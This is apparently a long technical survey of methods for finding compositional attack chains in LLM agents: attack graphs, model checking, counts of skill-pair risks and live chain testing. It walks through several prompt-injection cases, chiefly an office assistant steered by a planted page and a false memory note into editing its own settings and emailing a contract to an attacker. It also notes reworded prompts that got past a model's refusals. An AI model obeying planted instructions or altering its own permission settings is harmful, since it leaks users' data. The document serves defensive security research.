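Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006), in *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, tried a tool of this kind on a network of only 10 computers with five vulnerabilities each. The tool ran for about 15 minutes and produced a graph with 10 million edges. Much of the graph is repetitive. If an intruder can break into two computers in either order, the graph contains both orders, even though the intruder ends up in the same position.

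More hardware makes it possible to build larger attack graphs, but only up to a limit. Li and Hale (2025), in *Attack Graph Generation on HPC Clusters*, used a computing cluster to build a state graph for a network of 150 computers, 30 of them vulnerable. The graph had about 5.9 million states and 56.6 million edges, and took up 13.5 gigabytes. The vulnerable computers could in principle form about a billion combinations, but the graph stayed smaller because an attacker had to break into a server before reaching the workstations behind it. An agent may have few such barriers because its model can often call any tool at any time.

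### Logical graphs, and attackers who never lose ground

A logical attack graph avoids the explosion by having one node for each fact. Ou and colleagues built theirs with MulVAL, a program that derives new facts from old ones using rules written in Datalog. Spera translated the closure calculation into the same language. Under one of MulVAL's rules, an attacker can run code on a computer if a program on it accepts connections, the program has a flaw that lets outsiders take control, and the attacker can connect to the program.

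The graph has OR nodes for derived facts, because a fact can have several causes, and AND nodes for uses of rules, because a rule needs all its conditions. In an example from Ou and colleagues, an attacker breaks into a web server and from there changes files on a file server, through either a software flaw or badly configured file sharing. The attacker hides a malicious program among the files and waits for someone at a workstation to run it. The graph shows two causes for the fact "the attacker can change files on the file server", but it shows everything that follows from this fact only once.

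This saving depends on monotonicity, the assumption that an attacker never loses anything already gained. Ammann and colleagues pointed out in 2002 that most attacks on computer networks fit this assumption, because an intruder rarely has to give up one privilege to gain another. If every gain is permanent, an attacker who can make two facts true separately can eventually make both true at once. The analyst therefore doesn't need to record which facts are true at the same time, and one node per fact is enough.

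Ou and colleagues prove that, for a fixed set of rules, the graph's size grows at most in proportion to *N*², where *N* is the number of computers in the network. The *N*² comes from the rule that an attacker who controls one computer can reach any other computer the network lets it connect to. MulVAL may have to try this rule on every pair of computers. In tests, the running time for the worst kind of network grew somewhat faster than *N*², partly because looking up facts took longer as the table of facts grew. MulVAL still handled 1,000 fully connected computers on a PC with one gigabyte of memory.

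The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of the computation needed for agents. A rule that combines a tool for reading, a tool for changing settings and a tool for sending data has three places to fill, so an agent with 100 tools allows at most a million combinations, which a computer can easily check.

Listing every path separately can be impractical, because even a small graph can have exponentially many paths. An earlier version of MulVAL that printed paths one at a time broke down on a real network of 20 machines. An analyst studying a large system should keep the graph and trace only the paths to a particular outcome.

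Rules can also support each other in a circle. Someone who can run programs as an administrator can change files, and someone who can change files can plant a program that an administrator will run. MulVAL stores what it has already derived, so it doesn't loop forever, but the circle may still appear in the graph as if it were a valid explanation. Ou and colleagues suggest testing whether fact A is a genuine reason for fact B by deleting B and checking whether A can still be derived.

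Attack graphs of agents with memory contain many cycles. For example, planted text in the model's input leads the agent to save a note containing that text, and retrieving the note puts the text back in the input. The note can keep the attack going, but the text must first have reached the input some other way.

### The office assistant's graph

Seven rules are enough to describe the contract theft, whether the assistant follows the instructions on the planted page immediately or stores a false note and acts on it later.

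| Rule | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch | The attacker can plant text on a page that the assistant will fetch | The planted text is in the model's input |
| Obey at once | The planted text is in the model's input, and the model follows instructions on web pages | The model sets out to email the contract to the attacker's address |
| Store | The planted text is in the model's input, and the assistant saves facts from web pages | A false note is in memory |
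| Obey later | The false note is in memory, and the user asks the assistant to send the contract to the supplier | The model sets out to email the contract to the attacker's address |
| Edit | The model has set out to do this, and the assistant can edit its settings file | The attacker's address is on the approved list |
| Read | The model has set out to do this, and the assistant can read local files | The contract is in the model's input |
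| Send | The address is on the list, the contract is in the model's input, and the assistant can send email | The attacker has the contract |

In Datalog, the edit rule might be `approved(Address) :- target(Address), canEdit(settings)`. The sign `:-` means "if", the comma means "and", and the capital letter makes `Address` a variable, so the rule works for any address.

Working back from the theft gives two paths:

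- fetch → obey at once → edit and read → send
- fetch → store → obey later → edit and read → send

Both paths begin with the fetched page and share the settings edit, the file read and the email, so they differ only in the middle. The graph doesn't order the edit and the read, because neither depends on the other. A state graph would need a separate route for each order.

For this one theft, the difference in size is small. The logical graph has six derived facts, and a state graph would have 13 states. But suppose the attacker wants any of ten files. The logical graph now has 24 derived facts, because each file adds two, one for being in the model's input and one for being in the attacker's hands. The state graph has

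3 + 2 × (2¹⁰ + 3¹⁰) = 120,149 states.

The 3 counts the states before the model starts trying to write to the attacker. After that, the false note may or may not be in memory, which gives the factor of 2. Until the attacker's address is on the list, each of the ten files is either unread or read, which gives 2¹⁰ possibilities. Once the address is on the list, a file can also have been sent, which gives 3¹⁰.

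### Where the assumption fits agents badly

An attacker sometimes loses what an earlier step gained. The session ends and the planted text leaves the model's input, or the user deletes the false note. A logical graph doesn't represent these losses, so it can join steps that could never happen close enough together. For example, it would include a path in which the model reads the planted page today and acts on it next month, even if the assistant had saved nothing.

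Ou and colleagues argue that ignoring losses does little harm, because most attacks stem from how people configure their systems, and a configuration stays the same until someone changes it. This argument fits the office assistant's settings file, but it applies poorly to the text in its model's input. For that text, ignoring losses leads mostly to false alarms, which are safer than missed attacks but still take an analyst time to rule out.

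The facts can also be too coarse. *Symbolic Attack Chain Generation from Atomic Red Team Techniques* (Varunsegar, 2026) used planning software to join known attack techniques by their conditions and results. In a test on Windows, the same command with the same password failed until the researcher changed one setting, which showed that having administrator rights is different from being able to use them over the network. An earlier set of facts had treated the two as the same, so the software could produce a plan that passed every check but wouldn't work.

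The office assistant's graph may contain a similar mistake. Under the rule for sending email, the email tool accepts an address as soon as it is in the settings file. But if the tool reads the file only when the assistant starts, the attacker can't complete the theft until the next restart. The analyst should then split the fact into "the address is in the file" and "the email tool has loaded the address". In GitHub Copilot, the settings change took effect immediately, so one fact would have been enough.

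### ATAG and its two test applications

ATAG, which Gandhi and colleagues published in June 2025, extends MulVAL to multi-agent applications. An analyst records which agent receives the user's request, which one produces the answer, what tools each agent has, how data passes between agents, and which agents interact with outside systems. The analyst also records the model behind each agent, the known attacks that work on that model, and any missing safeguards.

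The known attacks come from a database that the researchers started because no standard one existed for language models. At publication it held 44 records on 37 model versions, drawn from three papers and the team's own experiments. Each record links an attack to the exact model version it was tried on, and lists the tools involved and, where available, the attack success rate. The version matters because a new one may resist an attack that worked on the old one.

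The researchers tried ATAG on two applications, both running on GPT-4o mini. One is a trip planner in which three agents in turn choose a city, research it and write an itinerary. An attacker alters the user's request so that it also tells the agents to prefer a certain blog. Hidden text on the blog recommends a supposed bar at a place the attacker chose, and the itinerary sends the traveller there.

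The other application answers email. A coordinating agent hands work to four others, which fetch, sort and rank messages and write replies. The attacker's first email gets the system to reveal its own instructions in a reply. A later email, disguised as an urgent work request, gets it to search the mailbox for confidential messages and send back their subjects, senders and opening words.

ATAG produced graphs of both attacks, and Gandhi and colleagues conclude that it "successfully captured all demonstrated vulnerabilities and attack paths". But they had written the rules for these same scenarios. The three rules for the trip planner match the three steps of the attack one to one. The result shows that MulVAL can represent attacks on agents, but it doesn't show that ATAG can find attacks its developers didn't anticipate.

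Some of the rules also fit the demonstration too closely. For example, the coded rule for stealing email requires the system to have leaked its instructions first, but an attacker who already knew how the system worked could skip that step. Because preventing the leak also prevents the theft in the graph, a team might fix only the leak and leave the email exposed.

ATAG's facts record which channel data passes through, but its published rules treat memory and direct messages alike, even though the difference matters for a single agent with a memory. None of the facts describes an agent's ability to change its own settings, so the office assistant's graph would need more facts and rules.

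### Is it better to list steps than whole attacks?

An attack graph, then, is also a list, and like a closure it contains only the steps that somebody thought of.

Listing steps still has a large advantage, because steps can combine. If an attack has five stages and three ways of carrying out each one, fifteen rules cover all 3⁵ = 243 versions, while a list of whole attacks would need 243 rows. In the office assistant's case, one extra rule for text planted in a shared document would add two paths without anyone having to think of them separately, since the assistant could obey the text at once or store it for later.

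The disadvantage is that one mistake can affect many paths. Leaving out one of the 15 rules hides 81 versions of the attack, whereas leaving out one row hides only one. A wrong rule can add just as many false paths. The graph is still the better choice because a team can realistically review 15 rules but probably couldn't write 243 rows. However, the team gets this benefit only if it writes each rule in terms of what a step needs and what it produces. ATAG's rules mostly refer to the previous weakness in a particular story, so they can't combine in many new ways.

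Stevanovic and Wachter (2026), in *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting*, give some idea of how much the rules matter. They used a language model to help write MulVAL rules for attacks on websites, and took the starting facts from three security scanners. The system produced a graph with at least one path to an attacker's goal for each of 54 hacking exercises with known solutions, typically in about 25 seconds.

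Yet on average the graphs included only 53.7% of the kinds of vulnerability that the solutions required. They included every required kind in just over half of the exercises. On average, 83.9% of the paths were unrelated to the required vulnerabilities. So a graph that reaches the attacker's goal may still omit the real attack, and a team that counted its paths would greatly overestimate the number of ways in. The exercises used websites rather than agents, but an agent's behaviour is probably no easier to turn into rules.

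### Getting the facts from code

The starting facts are easier to improve than the rules. An analyst who relies on descriptions of tools will miss anything they leave out. ACaM, a system from Penn State and IBM, reads an agent's source code instead. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two small tools. One fetches the news and stores its access key in data that all the tools share. The other sends the shared data to a service that keeps the user's preferences. Together they leak the key, although each does its own job and neither description mentions a secret.

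ACaM uses ordinary program analysis to trace where data goes. It asks a language model only questions of meaning, such as whether a check in the code is there to protect a privilege, and the model can't overrule anything the program analysis has established. Santra and colleagues hid leaks in agents and compared ACaM with language models doing the whole job. The language models usually identified the secret and the place where it left the agent, but they failed to give the full path between them 40% of the time, compared with 7% for ACaM.

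ACaM found 123 paths in its most serious category across 43 real agents, and the researchers confirmed by hand that all of them existed in the code. They also built working attacks for ten of the serious findings. In one agent, five separate entry points led to the same unprotected tool for running code. The language models they tried for comparison tended to stop at the first path they found, which makes them poorly suited to counting exposure.

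ACaM reported 1,920 paths in total, but that count is less informative than the 123. About 88% of the 1,920 were ways for untrusted text to reach a model. ACaM is also designed to assume the worst. Once untrusted text is in a model's input, ACaM treats every tool the model can call as within the attacker's reach and assumes that filters block nothing. Another AI system, not a person, checked most of the less serious paths.

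ACaM also depends on a list, since it searches for nine families of pattern, such as a secret being sent to an outside service. A language model can propose further properties to check for a particular agent, and two of the ten confirmed attacks were found only through these proposals. ACaM will still miss any pattern that is neither on the researchers' list nor proposed by the model.

### Model checking: searching for unforeseen sequences

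Model checking turns the task round. The analyst describes how the system can behave and what must never happen, and leaves the software to look for a sequence that leads there. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, describe the method using a checker called TLC. It needs three things:

- a starting state;
- the actions that can change the state, including those of the attacker;
- an invariant, which is a condition that must hold in every state.

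One of their invariants is that an agent can delegate only permissions it originally held. TLC explores every state that the actions can reach, within limits the analyst sets. If a state breaks the invariant, TLC produces a counterexample, which is the shortest sequence of actions that leads to that state.

The analyst still has to list the actions, but doesn't have to guess their order or decide in advance which ones belong to an attack. Unlike a rule in a logical graph, an action can also remove something, such as a permission or a saved note.

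This makes a difference for the office assistant. Suppose that after hearing about the risk, the company switches off the assistant's ability to edit its settings. The invariant is that no email goes to the attacker while editing is off. A checker would find this counterexample:

1. The assistant fetches the planted page.
2. The model obeys it.
3. The assistant adds the attacker's address to its settings.
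4. The company switches editing off.
5. The assistant reads the contract.
6. It sends the contract to the attacker.

A logical graph that started from the assistant's remaining abilities and a clean list of addresses would contain no path to the theft. The checker finds one because it also covers the case in which the company switches off editing after the list has already been altered. The remedy is to clean up the list as well as switch off editing.

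This requires tracking whole states again, which brings back the state explosion. Analysts keep the search manageable by modelling only a few sessions, agents and messages.

### What AgentThread found in five protocols

AgentThread is the largest use of this method so far in published studies of agent protocols, the rules by which agents exchange messages with tools and with each other. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues published it in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* in June 2026 as a successor to AgentRFC. They examined the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Agent2Agent and three other protocols.

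AgentThread starts from the protocols' own documents. Software helps extract each requirement and labels it a "must", a "should" or optional. AgentThread then turns the requirements into models and uses the model checker TLC to check each invariant separately, so that one failure doesn't hide another. When an invariant fails, it replays the counterexample on real software where possible.

The team applied 11 security checks to each of the five protocols. Of the 55 results, 10 were passes, 35 were failures, and 10 didn't apply. Tests on real software confirmed 12 of the failures. In one, MCP required tool servers to clean their output, but the standard software kit let all five test injections through unchanged.

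Other failures mean only that a protocol has no rule covering the behavior. Agent2Agent, for example, sets no limit on what an agent may pass to another, so an agent that passes too much violates the researchers' invariant but still complies with the protocol.

Some counterexamples needed no attacker. In the MCP model, the credential issued for a session could stay valid after the session closed normally. This result is already partly out of date because the July 2026 version of MCP removed built-in sessions.

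The team then joined the protocols in eight pairs, including MCP with itself, and checked 43 further security requirements. Thirty failed, in addition to the 35 failures in single protocols, for a total of 65. Zheng and Zhang's earlier version, from March 2026, had 33 failures in single protocols and 20 in joined ones, so figures from the two papers shouldn't be mixed.

In the main example, an agent receives a tool's output through MCP with an instruction hidden in it. A bridge, the software that connects MCP to Agent2Agent, passes the text to a coordinating agent on the Agent2Agent side. Another agent then receives more authority than anyone had granted it. MCP let the text in, and Agent2Agent didn't limit delegation. The extra authority appears only when both weaknesses are present, and neither protocol's logs cover the bridge. Zheng and colleagues found that no protocol assigns responsibility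 for security at such a junction. An assessor therefore can't look up the missing control in either protocol's documents.

These figures don't measure how often working systems fail. The researchers chose the 43 requirements themselves, and the evidence for six of the eight pairs comes only from models. The searches also stopped at 12 operations, and no model joined more than two protocols, so finding no counterexample doesn't prove that a system is safe. MITRE's record of the remote control attack on OpenClaw has 18 steps, so a search that treated each step as one operation would have missed it.

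### Uncertain models and changing facts

Both kinds of analysis need each fact to be either true or false, but a language model's behaviour is rarely that clear-cut. The office assistant's graph contains the fact "the model follows instructions on web pages", which may be true for one wording of the instructions and false for another. When Santra and colleagues tried their ten attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5, the model blocked the blunt versions, but all ten succeeded after they reworded the prompts. An analyst who had recorded the model as safe after the first round would have removed real attack paths from the graph.

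Recording the model as unsafe is the more cautious choice, but it makes a path that works once in a thousand attempts look the same as one that works every time. Gandhi and colleagues' database has success rates for many attacks, but the graph records an attack that succeeds 64% of the time only as a vulnerability that exists. ATAG uses the rates separately, to calculate risk scores. Safeguards are also all or nothing in ATAG's rules. A filter on the first agent's input removes the whole trip planner attack, however often the filter fails in practice.

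Self-modification causes a different problem, because it may make the starting facts false after the analyst has recorded them. The edit rule accounts for one such change in the office assistant, but Santra and colleagues leave out code that changes itself after deployment.

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) notes that when a skill changes an agent's configuration, the change affects everything the agent does afterwards, including work unrelated to the skill. It describes a flaw that let a project's settings redirect all of an agent's traffic, including login tokens, to an attacker's web address. If the office assistant's settings file contained an address like that, a single edit to the file could send the contract to an attacker as soon as the assistant read the contract. The assistant's graph shows email as the only way out, so a team that relied on the graph might remove the email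 tool and still leak the contract.

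## Counting unsafe combinations of tools and skills

An attack graph describes one agent at a time. Someone who runs a public registry of skills, or approves skills for a whole company, has to think about combinations that users haven't installed yet. It is possible to estimate how many of these are dangerous without running any of them:

1. Label each skill with what it can do, such as read files.
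2. Decide which combinations of labels to forbid.
3. Set aside any skill that already has a forbidden combination by itself.
4. Join the labels of every pair of remaining skills, and count the pairs that now have a forbidden combination.
5. Have people audit a sample of the hits to estimate how many are real.

Joining the labels applies the idea behind Spera's theorem, that two safe parts can be unsafe together, to a real collection.

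### From 1,520 skills to 47,075 flagged pairs

Wang and colleagues published such a count in June 2026, using their capability checker, SkillReact. They tried to download all 5,128 skills listed on ClawHub, a public registry, and obtained 1,520. SkillReact searches each skill's instructions and code for text that suggests a capability. For example, it applies the label "outgoing connection" when it finds a web address or a download command.

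Of the 1,520 skills, 869 matched a forbidden pattern on their own. The other 651 passed, and they form 651 × 650 / 2 = 211,575 pairs. SkillReact flagged 47,075 of these pairs, or 22.25% (95% confidence interval 19.98% to 24.61%).

Most of the flagged pairs combined a skill that could read files with one that could open outgoing connections. No skill that passed alone could do both, so each of the 33,708 pairs flagged for this combination had one reader and one sender. This total and the counts for other patterns imply that 159 of the 651 skills could read files and 212 could open outgoing connections (159 × 212 = 33,708). When the researchers switched off the detector for outgoing connections, the share of flagged pairs fell by 92%.

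### How many of the flags are real

A pair can match several patterns, so the 47,075 pairs produced 78,878 hits. Wang and colleagues sampled 20 hits for each pattern. Two language models from different companies judged each sampled hit, and then a person reviewed all 200. A hit counted as real if the skills actually had the capabilities and the harm was plausible.

| Pattern | Capabilities it joins | Flagged pairs | Real hits out of 20 |
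|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | Read files, connect out | 33,708 | 2 |
| Environment exfiltration | Read environment settings, connect out | 17,808 | 5 |
| Credential theft | Use credentials, connect out | 13,568 | 5 |
| Lethal trifecta | Use credentials, read files, connect out | 6,996 | 5 |
| System reconnaissance | Read system details, connect out | 2,968 | 3 |
| Privilege escalation | Read environment settings, start programs | 1,176 | 9 |
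| Persistent backdoor | Write files, start programs | 1,022 | 5 |
| Dropper | Connect out, write files, start programs | 797 | 2 |
| Lateral movement | Use credentials, connect out, start programs | 779 | 2 |
| Reverse shell | Accept connections, start programs | 56 | 1 |

Of the 200 audited hits, 39 (19.5%) were real. Weighting each pattern by its number of flagged pairs gives 18.2%, with an interval from 11.3% to 27.4%. The interval is wide partly because data exfiltration makes up 43% of all hits, but the audit covered only 20 data exfiltration hits. One more real hit among those 20 would have raised the weighted figure to about 20%.

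The 18.2% is the share of hits that are real, but the share of pairs that are unsafe would be more useful to a registry. If 18.2% of all 78,878 hits are real, there are about 14,356 real hits. Every unsafe pair has at least one real hit, so at most about 14,356 pairs, or 6.78% of the total, are unsafe. This cap depends on the audit, and at the top of the audit's interval it would be about 10.2%.

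Wang and colleagues also give an estimate below the cap, 4.05% of pairs, or about 8,567. They get it by multiplying the 22.25% of pairs that SkillReact flagged by 18.2%. This assumes that the hits on any given pair are either all real or all false.

That assumption isn't quite enough, because real pairs may also match more patterns than false ones. Suppose SkillReact flags ten pairs. Two are real and match three patterns each, and the other eight are false and match one each. Then 6 of the 14 matches (43%) come from real pairs, but only 20% of the pairs are real. Wang and colleagues accept that, for this reason, the true rate could be below 4.05%.

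In the table, every pair that matches the lethal trifecta also matches data exfiltration and credential theft. If the trifecta match is real, the other two probably are too. At the audited rate, about 1,750 pairs would each account for three real matches. Counting each of those pairs once lowers the cap from 6.78% to about 5.1%.

### What this means for someone with ten skills

If a user installs ten of the 651 skills at random, those skills form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. On average, 45 × 22.25% ≈ 10 of these pairs would be flagged, and 45 × 4.05% ≈ 1.8 would be unsafe. These averages are correct even though some pairs share a skill, because averages can always be added.

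The chance that the set contains at least one unsafe pair is harder to calculate, because each skill belongs to nine of the 45 pairs and a single dangerous skill can make several of them unsafe at once. If the pairs were independent, the chance would be 1 − (1 − 0.0405)⁴⁵, or about 84%.

Suppose 13 of the 651 skills were dangerous with every other skill and all other pairs were safe. About 4% of pairs would still be unsafe, but only 18% of random sets of ten would include any of the 13, and each of those sets would have at least nine unsafe pairs. The audit doesn't show whether the real risks are concentrated like this, so the chance that a random set of ten includes an unsafe pair could be far from 84%.

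The counts of file readers and senders are enough to calculate how often a set contains a flagged pair, though not how often it contains an unsafe one. A set of ten has no data exfiltration flag only if it has no file readers or no senders, which happens about 7.8% of the time (1 in 13). Treating the pairs as independent would give about 1 in 2,500.

Sets like these are also unusual. If the user chose ten skills at random from all 1,520, about one set in 5,000 would contain only skills that pass alone. Most users with ten skills probably have at least one that SkillReact would flag by itself, and the pair count excludes those skills.

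### Noisy labels, and patterns that are another list

SkillReact's labels are unreliable. When a language model relabelled 50 of the skills, its agreement with SkillReact averaged 0.17, where 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0.50 for outgoing connections but 0.03 for file reading. SkillReact can misinterpret ordinary prose, such as by counting "no API keys needed" as evidence that a skill uses credentials.

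The audit sampled only flagged pairs, so it can correct for false alarms but not for missed combinations. Its only reviewer also saw the two models' answers before deciding. The models agreed on 159 of the 200 sampled pairs, and the reviewer upheld their answer every time. The models may have been right, or their answers may have influenced the reviewer. Wang and colleagues recommend a second reviewer and a round in which the reviewer decides before seeing the models' answers.

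SkillReact's ten forbidden patterns are also a list, so they can miss some threats and keep flagging others that have been blocked. SkillReact would flag the office assistant for data exfiltration because it reads files and sends email. Removing the assistant's ability to edit its settings would block the contract theft, but SkillReact would still flag it, because the label for outgoing connections doesn't record whether the agent can send only to approved addresses. The list also has no pattern for false notes, so SkillReact wouldn't flag the combination of a skill that writes to the agent's memory and one that reads from it later.

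Wang and colleagues name the restriction to pairs as another limitation. It matters less than it seems for their own patterns, because every three-capability pattern contains a two-capability one. A set of individually safe skills can therefore match one of the ten patterns only if some pair in the set also matches one.

The restriction matters more for harms that need several capabilities, no two of which look suspicious together. The contract theft needs fetching, reading, emailing and editing, which could come from four different skills. The 651 skills form about 45.8 million groups of three and 7.4 billion groups of four. A checker can combine the labels of everything a particular user has installed instead of going through every group. SkillReact does this in under a millisecond whenever a user adds a skill, though it can only look for combinations that somebody has listed.

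Even a correct flag means only that the tools and skills for an unsafe combination are present. Wang and colleagues ran trials on live models to examine whether a model would combine them.

### What happened when researchers paired phone apps

Android phones posed a similar problem a decade earlier. Each app has its own permissions, but apps can send each other messages, so one app may use another to do something it isn't allowed to do itself.

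*COVERT* (Bagheri, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2015) looks for such cases in bundles of apps that a user might have on one phone. Its tool works out which permissions each app has and which messages it sends and accepts. It then searches for a path from an app that lacks a permission to one that has it and will use it on request. In one bundle, a dictionary app had no internet permission but could send a web address to a podcast player, which had the permission and didn't check which app had sent the address.

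The researchers also applied existing security rules to 50 malicious apps. The rules produced 30 hits when the tool checked each app alone, and 52 when it allowed for apps working together. In a separate bundle of 50 open-source apps, 18 of the tool's 30 warnings were real vulnerabilities.

That rate is much better than SkillReact's 18.2%, perhaps because COVERT looks for a route between the two apps as well as a forbidden combination. But the rate depends heavily on the test. In *Collusive Data Leak and More*, Bosu, Liu and colleagues (2017) ran COVERT on standard test apps with known leaks. It found 11 of the leaks and raised 323 false alarms.

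Bosu and colleagues also searched about 100,000 apps from Google's store with their own tool. They found 1,032,321 pairs in which one app could send another data that the receiver had no permission to see. Only 62 apps were senders in these pairs, so the risk was concentrated much as in the example of the 13 dangerous skills, and the number of pairs is far larger than the number of things to fix. Some pairs may also be harmless. The researchers examined ten risky pairs of various kinds by hand, and in five of them the receiving app wasn't built to process the data.

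An assessor with millions of pairs to check has to decide which to look at first. In *MR-Droid*, Liu, Cai and colleagues ranked 12,986,254 linked pairs of apps by how likely they were to be colluding, using features such as whether messages carried data or gave away permissions. They rated six pairs as high risk and confirmed all six. They confirmed 14 of the 169 medium-risk pairs and none of the ten low-risk pairs they checked.

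The ranking puts the worst pairs near the top. It is much less informative about the other 13 million, since finding nothing in ten random pairs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 26%. Liu and colleagues also kept unlikely links in their analysis because some colluding apps marked their messages with a rare label so that no other app would respond. A tool that ignored rare links to save time would have missed these apps.

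### SkillProbe and its 75,373 links

*SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited the 2,500 most downloaded skills on ClawHub in March 2026. Its method is closer than SkillReact's to tracing a handoff. It tags each skill with the risky outputs it can produce and the risky ways it uses its inputs. Nine rules then link outputs to inputs. For example, one rule links a skill that passes on unfiltered outside text to a skill that runs its input as a command. Another links misleading content to a skill that saves lasting information, a combination close to the office assistant's false note.

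The method is fast because the software tags each skill once and then matches tags instead of trying every combination. Its results are harder to interpret. Guo and colleagues found 499 skills with at least one risky link and drew a network with 75,373 links between them. They conclude that any two of these skills could easily trigger an attack when a task combines them.

The network doesn't support that conclusion, because it links any two skills that share a type of risk, whether or not one can pass its output to the other. A label shared by 239 skills produces 239 × 238 / 2 = 28,441 links, exactly the number reported for "fact poisoning", the rule about misleading content. The 75,373 links therefore mostly measure how many skills have similar weaknesses. They aren't tested attack chains, and it would be wrong to compare them with SkillReact's 47,075 flagged pairs.

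Guo and colleagues report that over 90% of popular skills failed a rigorous audit, but this includes the 59.8% that SkillProbe approved with minor findings. SkillProbe marked another 30.4% as needing further review. These shares depend on which language model does the auditing. When eight models audited the same 20 skills, the share marked for review ranged from 5% to 45%.

### Covering many combinations with few tests

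A count based on labels can't show how a combination behaves when it runs, and there are usually too many combinations to test them all. To run fewer tests, software testers often use a covering array, a table in which each row is one test and every combination of *t* settings appears in at least one row. The number *t* is the array's strength.

Take the office assistant with email always on and three other abilities that a tester can switch on or off. Testing every combination takes 2³ = 8 tests. Four are enough to cover every pair:

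| Test | Fetch pages | Read files | Edit settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | On | On | Off |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | Off | On | On |

In any two columns, each of the four combinations of on and off appears once. But the contract theft needs all three abilities, and no row has all three switched on. A team could run these four tests, report complete coverage of pairs and still miss the attack. An array of strength three would catch it, though with only three abilities that means running all eight possible tests.

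Testing every pair of options instead of every full combination reduces the number of tests much more in larger systems. Twenty settings with five options each have 5²⁰ combinations, or over 95 trillion, yet 45 tests can cover every pair, according to *Combinatorial Testing*. Covering larger groups takes more tests. With five options per setting, it takes at least 5⁴ = 625 tests to cover every group of four and at least 5⁶ = 15,625 to cover every group of six.

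The right strength depends on how many settings must coincide to cause a failure. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the American standards agency NIST, summarises research on this question that began in 1999. A fault involving two settings might appear only when, for example, an altitude is zero and a volume is below 2.2. Most of the failures studied involved one or two settings, progressively fewer involved three or more, and nearly all involved six or fewer. Several studies found that tests covering all groups of four to six settings caught every fault that exhaustive testing caught.

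The failures came from varied software, including medical devices, web browsers and a NASA database. But *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, which summarizes six of the studies, calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive". Kuhn (2012), one of the NIST researchers, also said that more empirical work was needed, and that the popular practice of testing only pairs wasn't enough.

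### Would the same rule hold for attackers?

The NIST evidence covers accidental failures, which people find in testing and ordinary use. But an attacker can look for a rare combination on purpose, as in the case of the colluding Android apps, which used unusual message labels.

In a tutorial on combinatorial testing, SBA Research (2019) points out that people first find the easy faults, which involve one or two factors. The faults that remain in well-used software therefore tend to involve more factors. A security team that blocks every dangerous pair of skills may likewise leave attackers with only combinations of three or more.

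Attackers are limited because every condition an attack needs must be true of the victim's system, so attacks that need many conditions will work on fewer victims. The contract theft needs four abilities, which an array of strength four would cover. A strength of four to six therefore seems a reasonable starting point for agents, but nobody has shown that attacks never need more than six factors.

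When an agent either has or lacks each ability, a team can often run fewer tests by switching all the abilities on, since that single configuration contains every combination of them. Covering arrays are more useful for choices that exclude one another. Suppose a team wants to test three models, three routes for planted text (a web page, a shared document or an email) and a memory that is either empty or full. There are 18 combinations, but nine tests can cover every pair of settings. The memory setting belongs in the array because legitimate records can crowd out a false one, so neither an empty nor a full memory is always the worst case.

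An ordinary covering array doesn't account for order, which can affect whether a control works in time. It also needs a short list of options for each setting, but an attack can be worded in too many ways to list. A row that passes with one version of the planted text may fail with the next, as Santra and colleagues found when they reworded their attacks.

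## Testing whole chains on running agents

Even when an agent has everything an attack needs, the model may refuse a step or lose track of the task halfway. A team has to run the attack on a copy of the agent to find out whether the agent would complete it.

### Setting up a test

For the contract theft, the team could take these steps:

1. Give a copy of the office assistant a fake contract and a mail server that delivers nothing.
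2. Plant the sentence on a test page and ask for a summary.
3. Open a new session and ask the assistant to send the contract to the supplier's accounts office.
4. Record every tool call with its input and result, and save the memory and the settings file after each session.
5. Check each link: whether the assistant saved the note, retrieved it, approved the address, read the contract and sent it.
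6. Repeat the test several times, and then again with parts of the attack or the agent removed.

The team needs the whole record because the cause of a failure may come many steps earlier. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes long runs in which the root cause came a median of 48 steps before the end. The strongest automated method found the exact step only 13.2% of the time. A team that planted the text can find the cause more easily, because it can search the record for the attacker's address.

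A test should score whether the chain formed separately from whether it caused harm. The chain has formed if the same false address passes from the page to the note, then to the settings file and the email. The harm is done if the contract is sent. If the assistant completes every step up to sending the email and then asks the user for confirmation, it has formed the chain without doing the harm. A team should also attribute harm to a chain only if the chain caused it. *ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench* (2026), a set of tests for chemistry agents, counts a result as a memory attack only if the agent wrote to its memory and read from it.

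The runs with parts removed are controls in the experimental sense, so "comparison runs" is a safer name for them here. For the office assistant, four would be useful:

| Comparison run | What the team learns |
|---|---|
| Ordinary page, all abilities on | Whether the assistant makes the mistake without an attack |
| Planted page, memory off | Whether the theft needs the false note |
| Planted page, settings file locked | Whether the assistant finds another way round the email restriction |
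| Ordinary page, and the user asks outright for the contract to go to the attacker's address | Whether the model would take the harmful step anyway |

### CompoSkill: finding likely chains and running them

An agent with dozens of skills has too many possible chains to run them all. *CompoSkill* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph to choose which to test. Each skill has a list of its inputs and outputs, drawn from seven kinds, such as files, commands and messages. An arrow runs from one skill to another if the first can supply any of the second's inputs, and its weight is the share of those inputs the first can supply. Each skill also has a risk rating of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.9.

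A chain starts with a skill that reads something sensitive and ends with one that can do damage, often with a "bridge" skill in between. Its score is the product of the arrow weights and the risk ratings of the two end skills. If both end skills are rated 0.9 and the two arrows have weights of 1 and 0.5, the score is 1 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405. Taking logarithms turns the product of weights into a sum, so an ordinary shortest-path program can find the highest-scoring chains. A filter then drops chains that make no sense for the job.

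The tests pair each of 76 job roles with five kinds of harm, for a total of 380 tasks. Each task has three versions, which makes 1,140 records: one clean, one with a planted instruction that names the skills to use, and one with a planted instruction that describes only the business steps. The last version represents a "black-box" attacker, who knows the victim's job but not which skills the victim has installed.

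In one example, an agent checking a system before launch searches the web and finds a request to compile the latest configuration into an audit report and send it to outside auditors. The agent does this with three skills, all of which a scanner had rated safe. The first reads the configuration, which contains database passwords, the second formats it as a report, and the third emails it out.

The researchers ran the tests on two agent platforms, Nanobot and OpenClaw. These are the black-box results:

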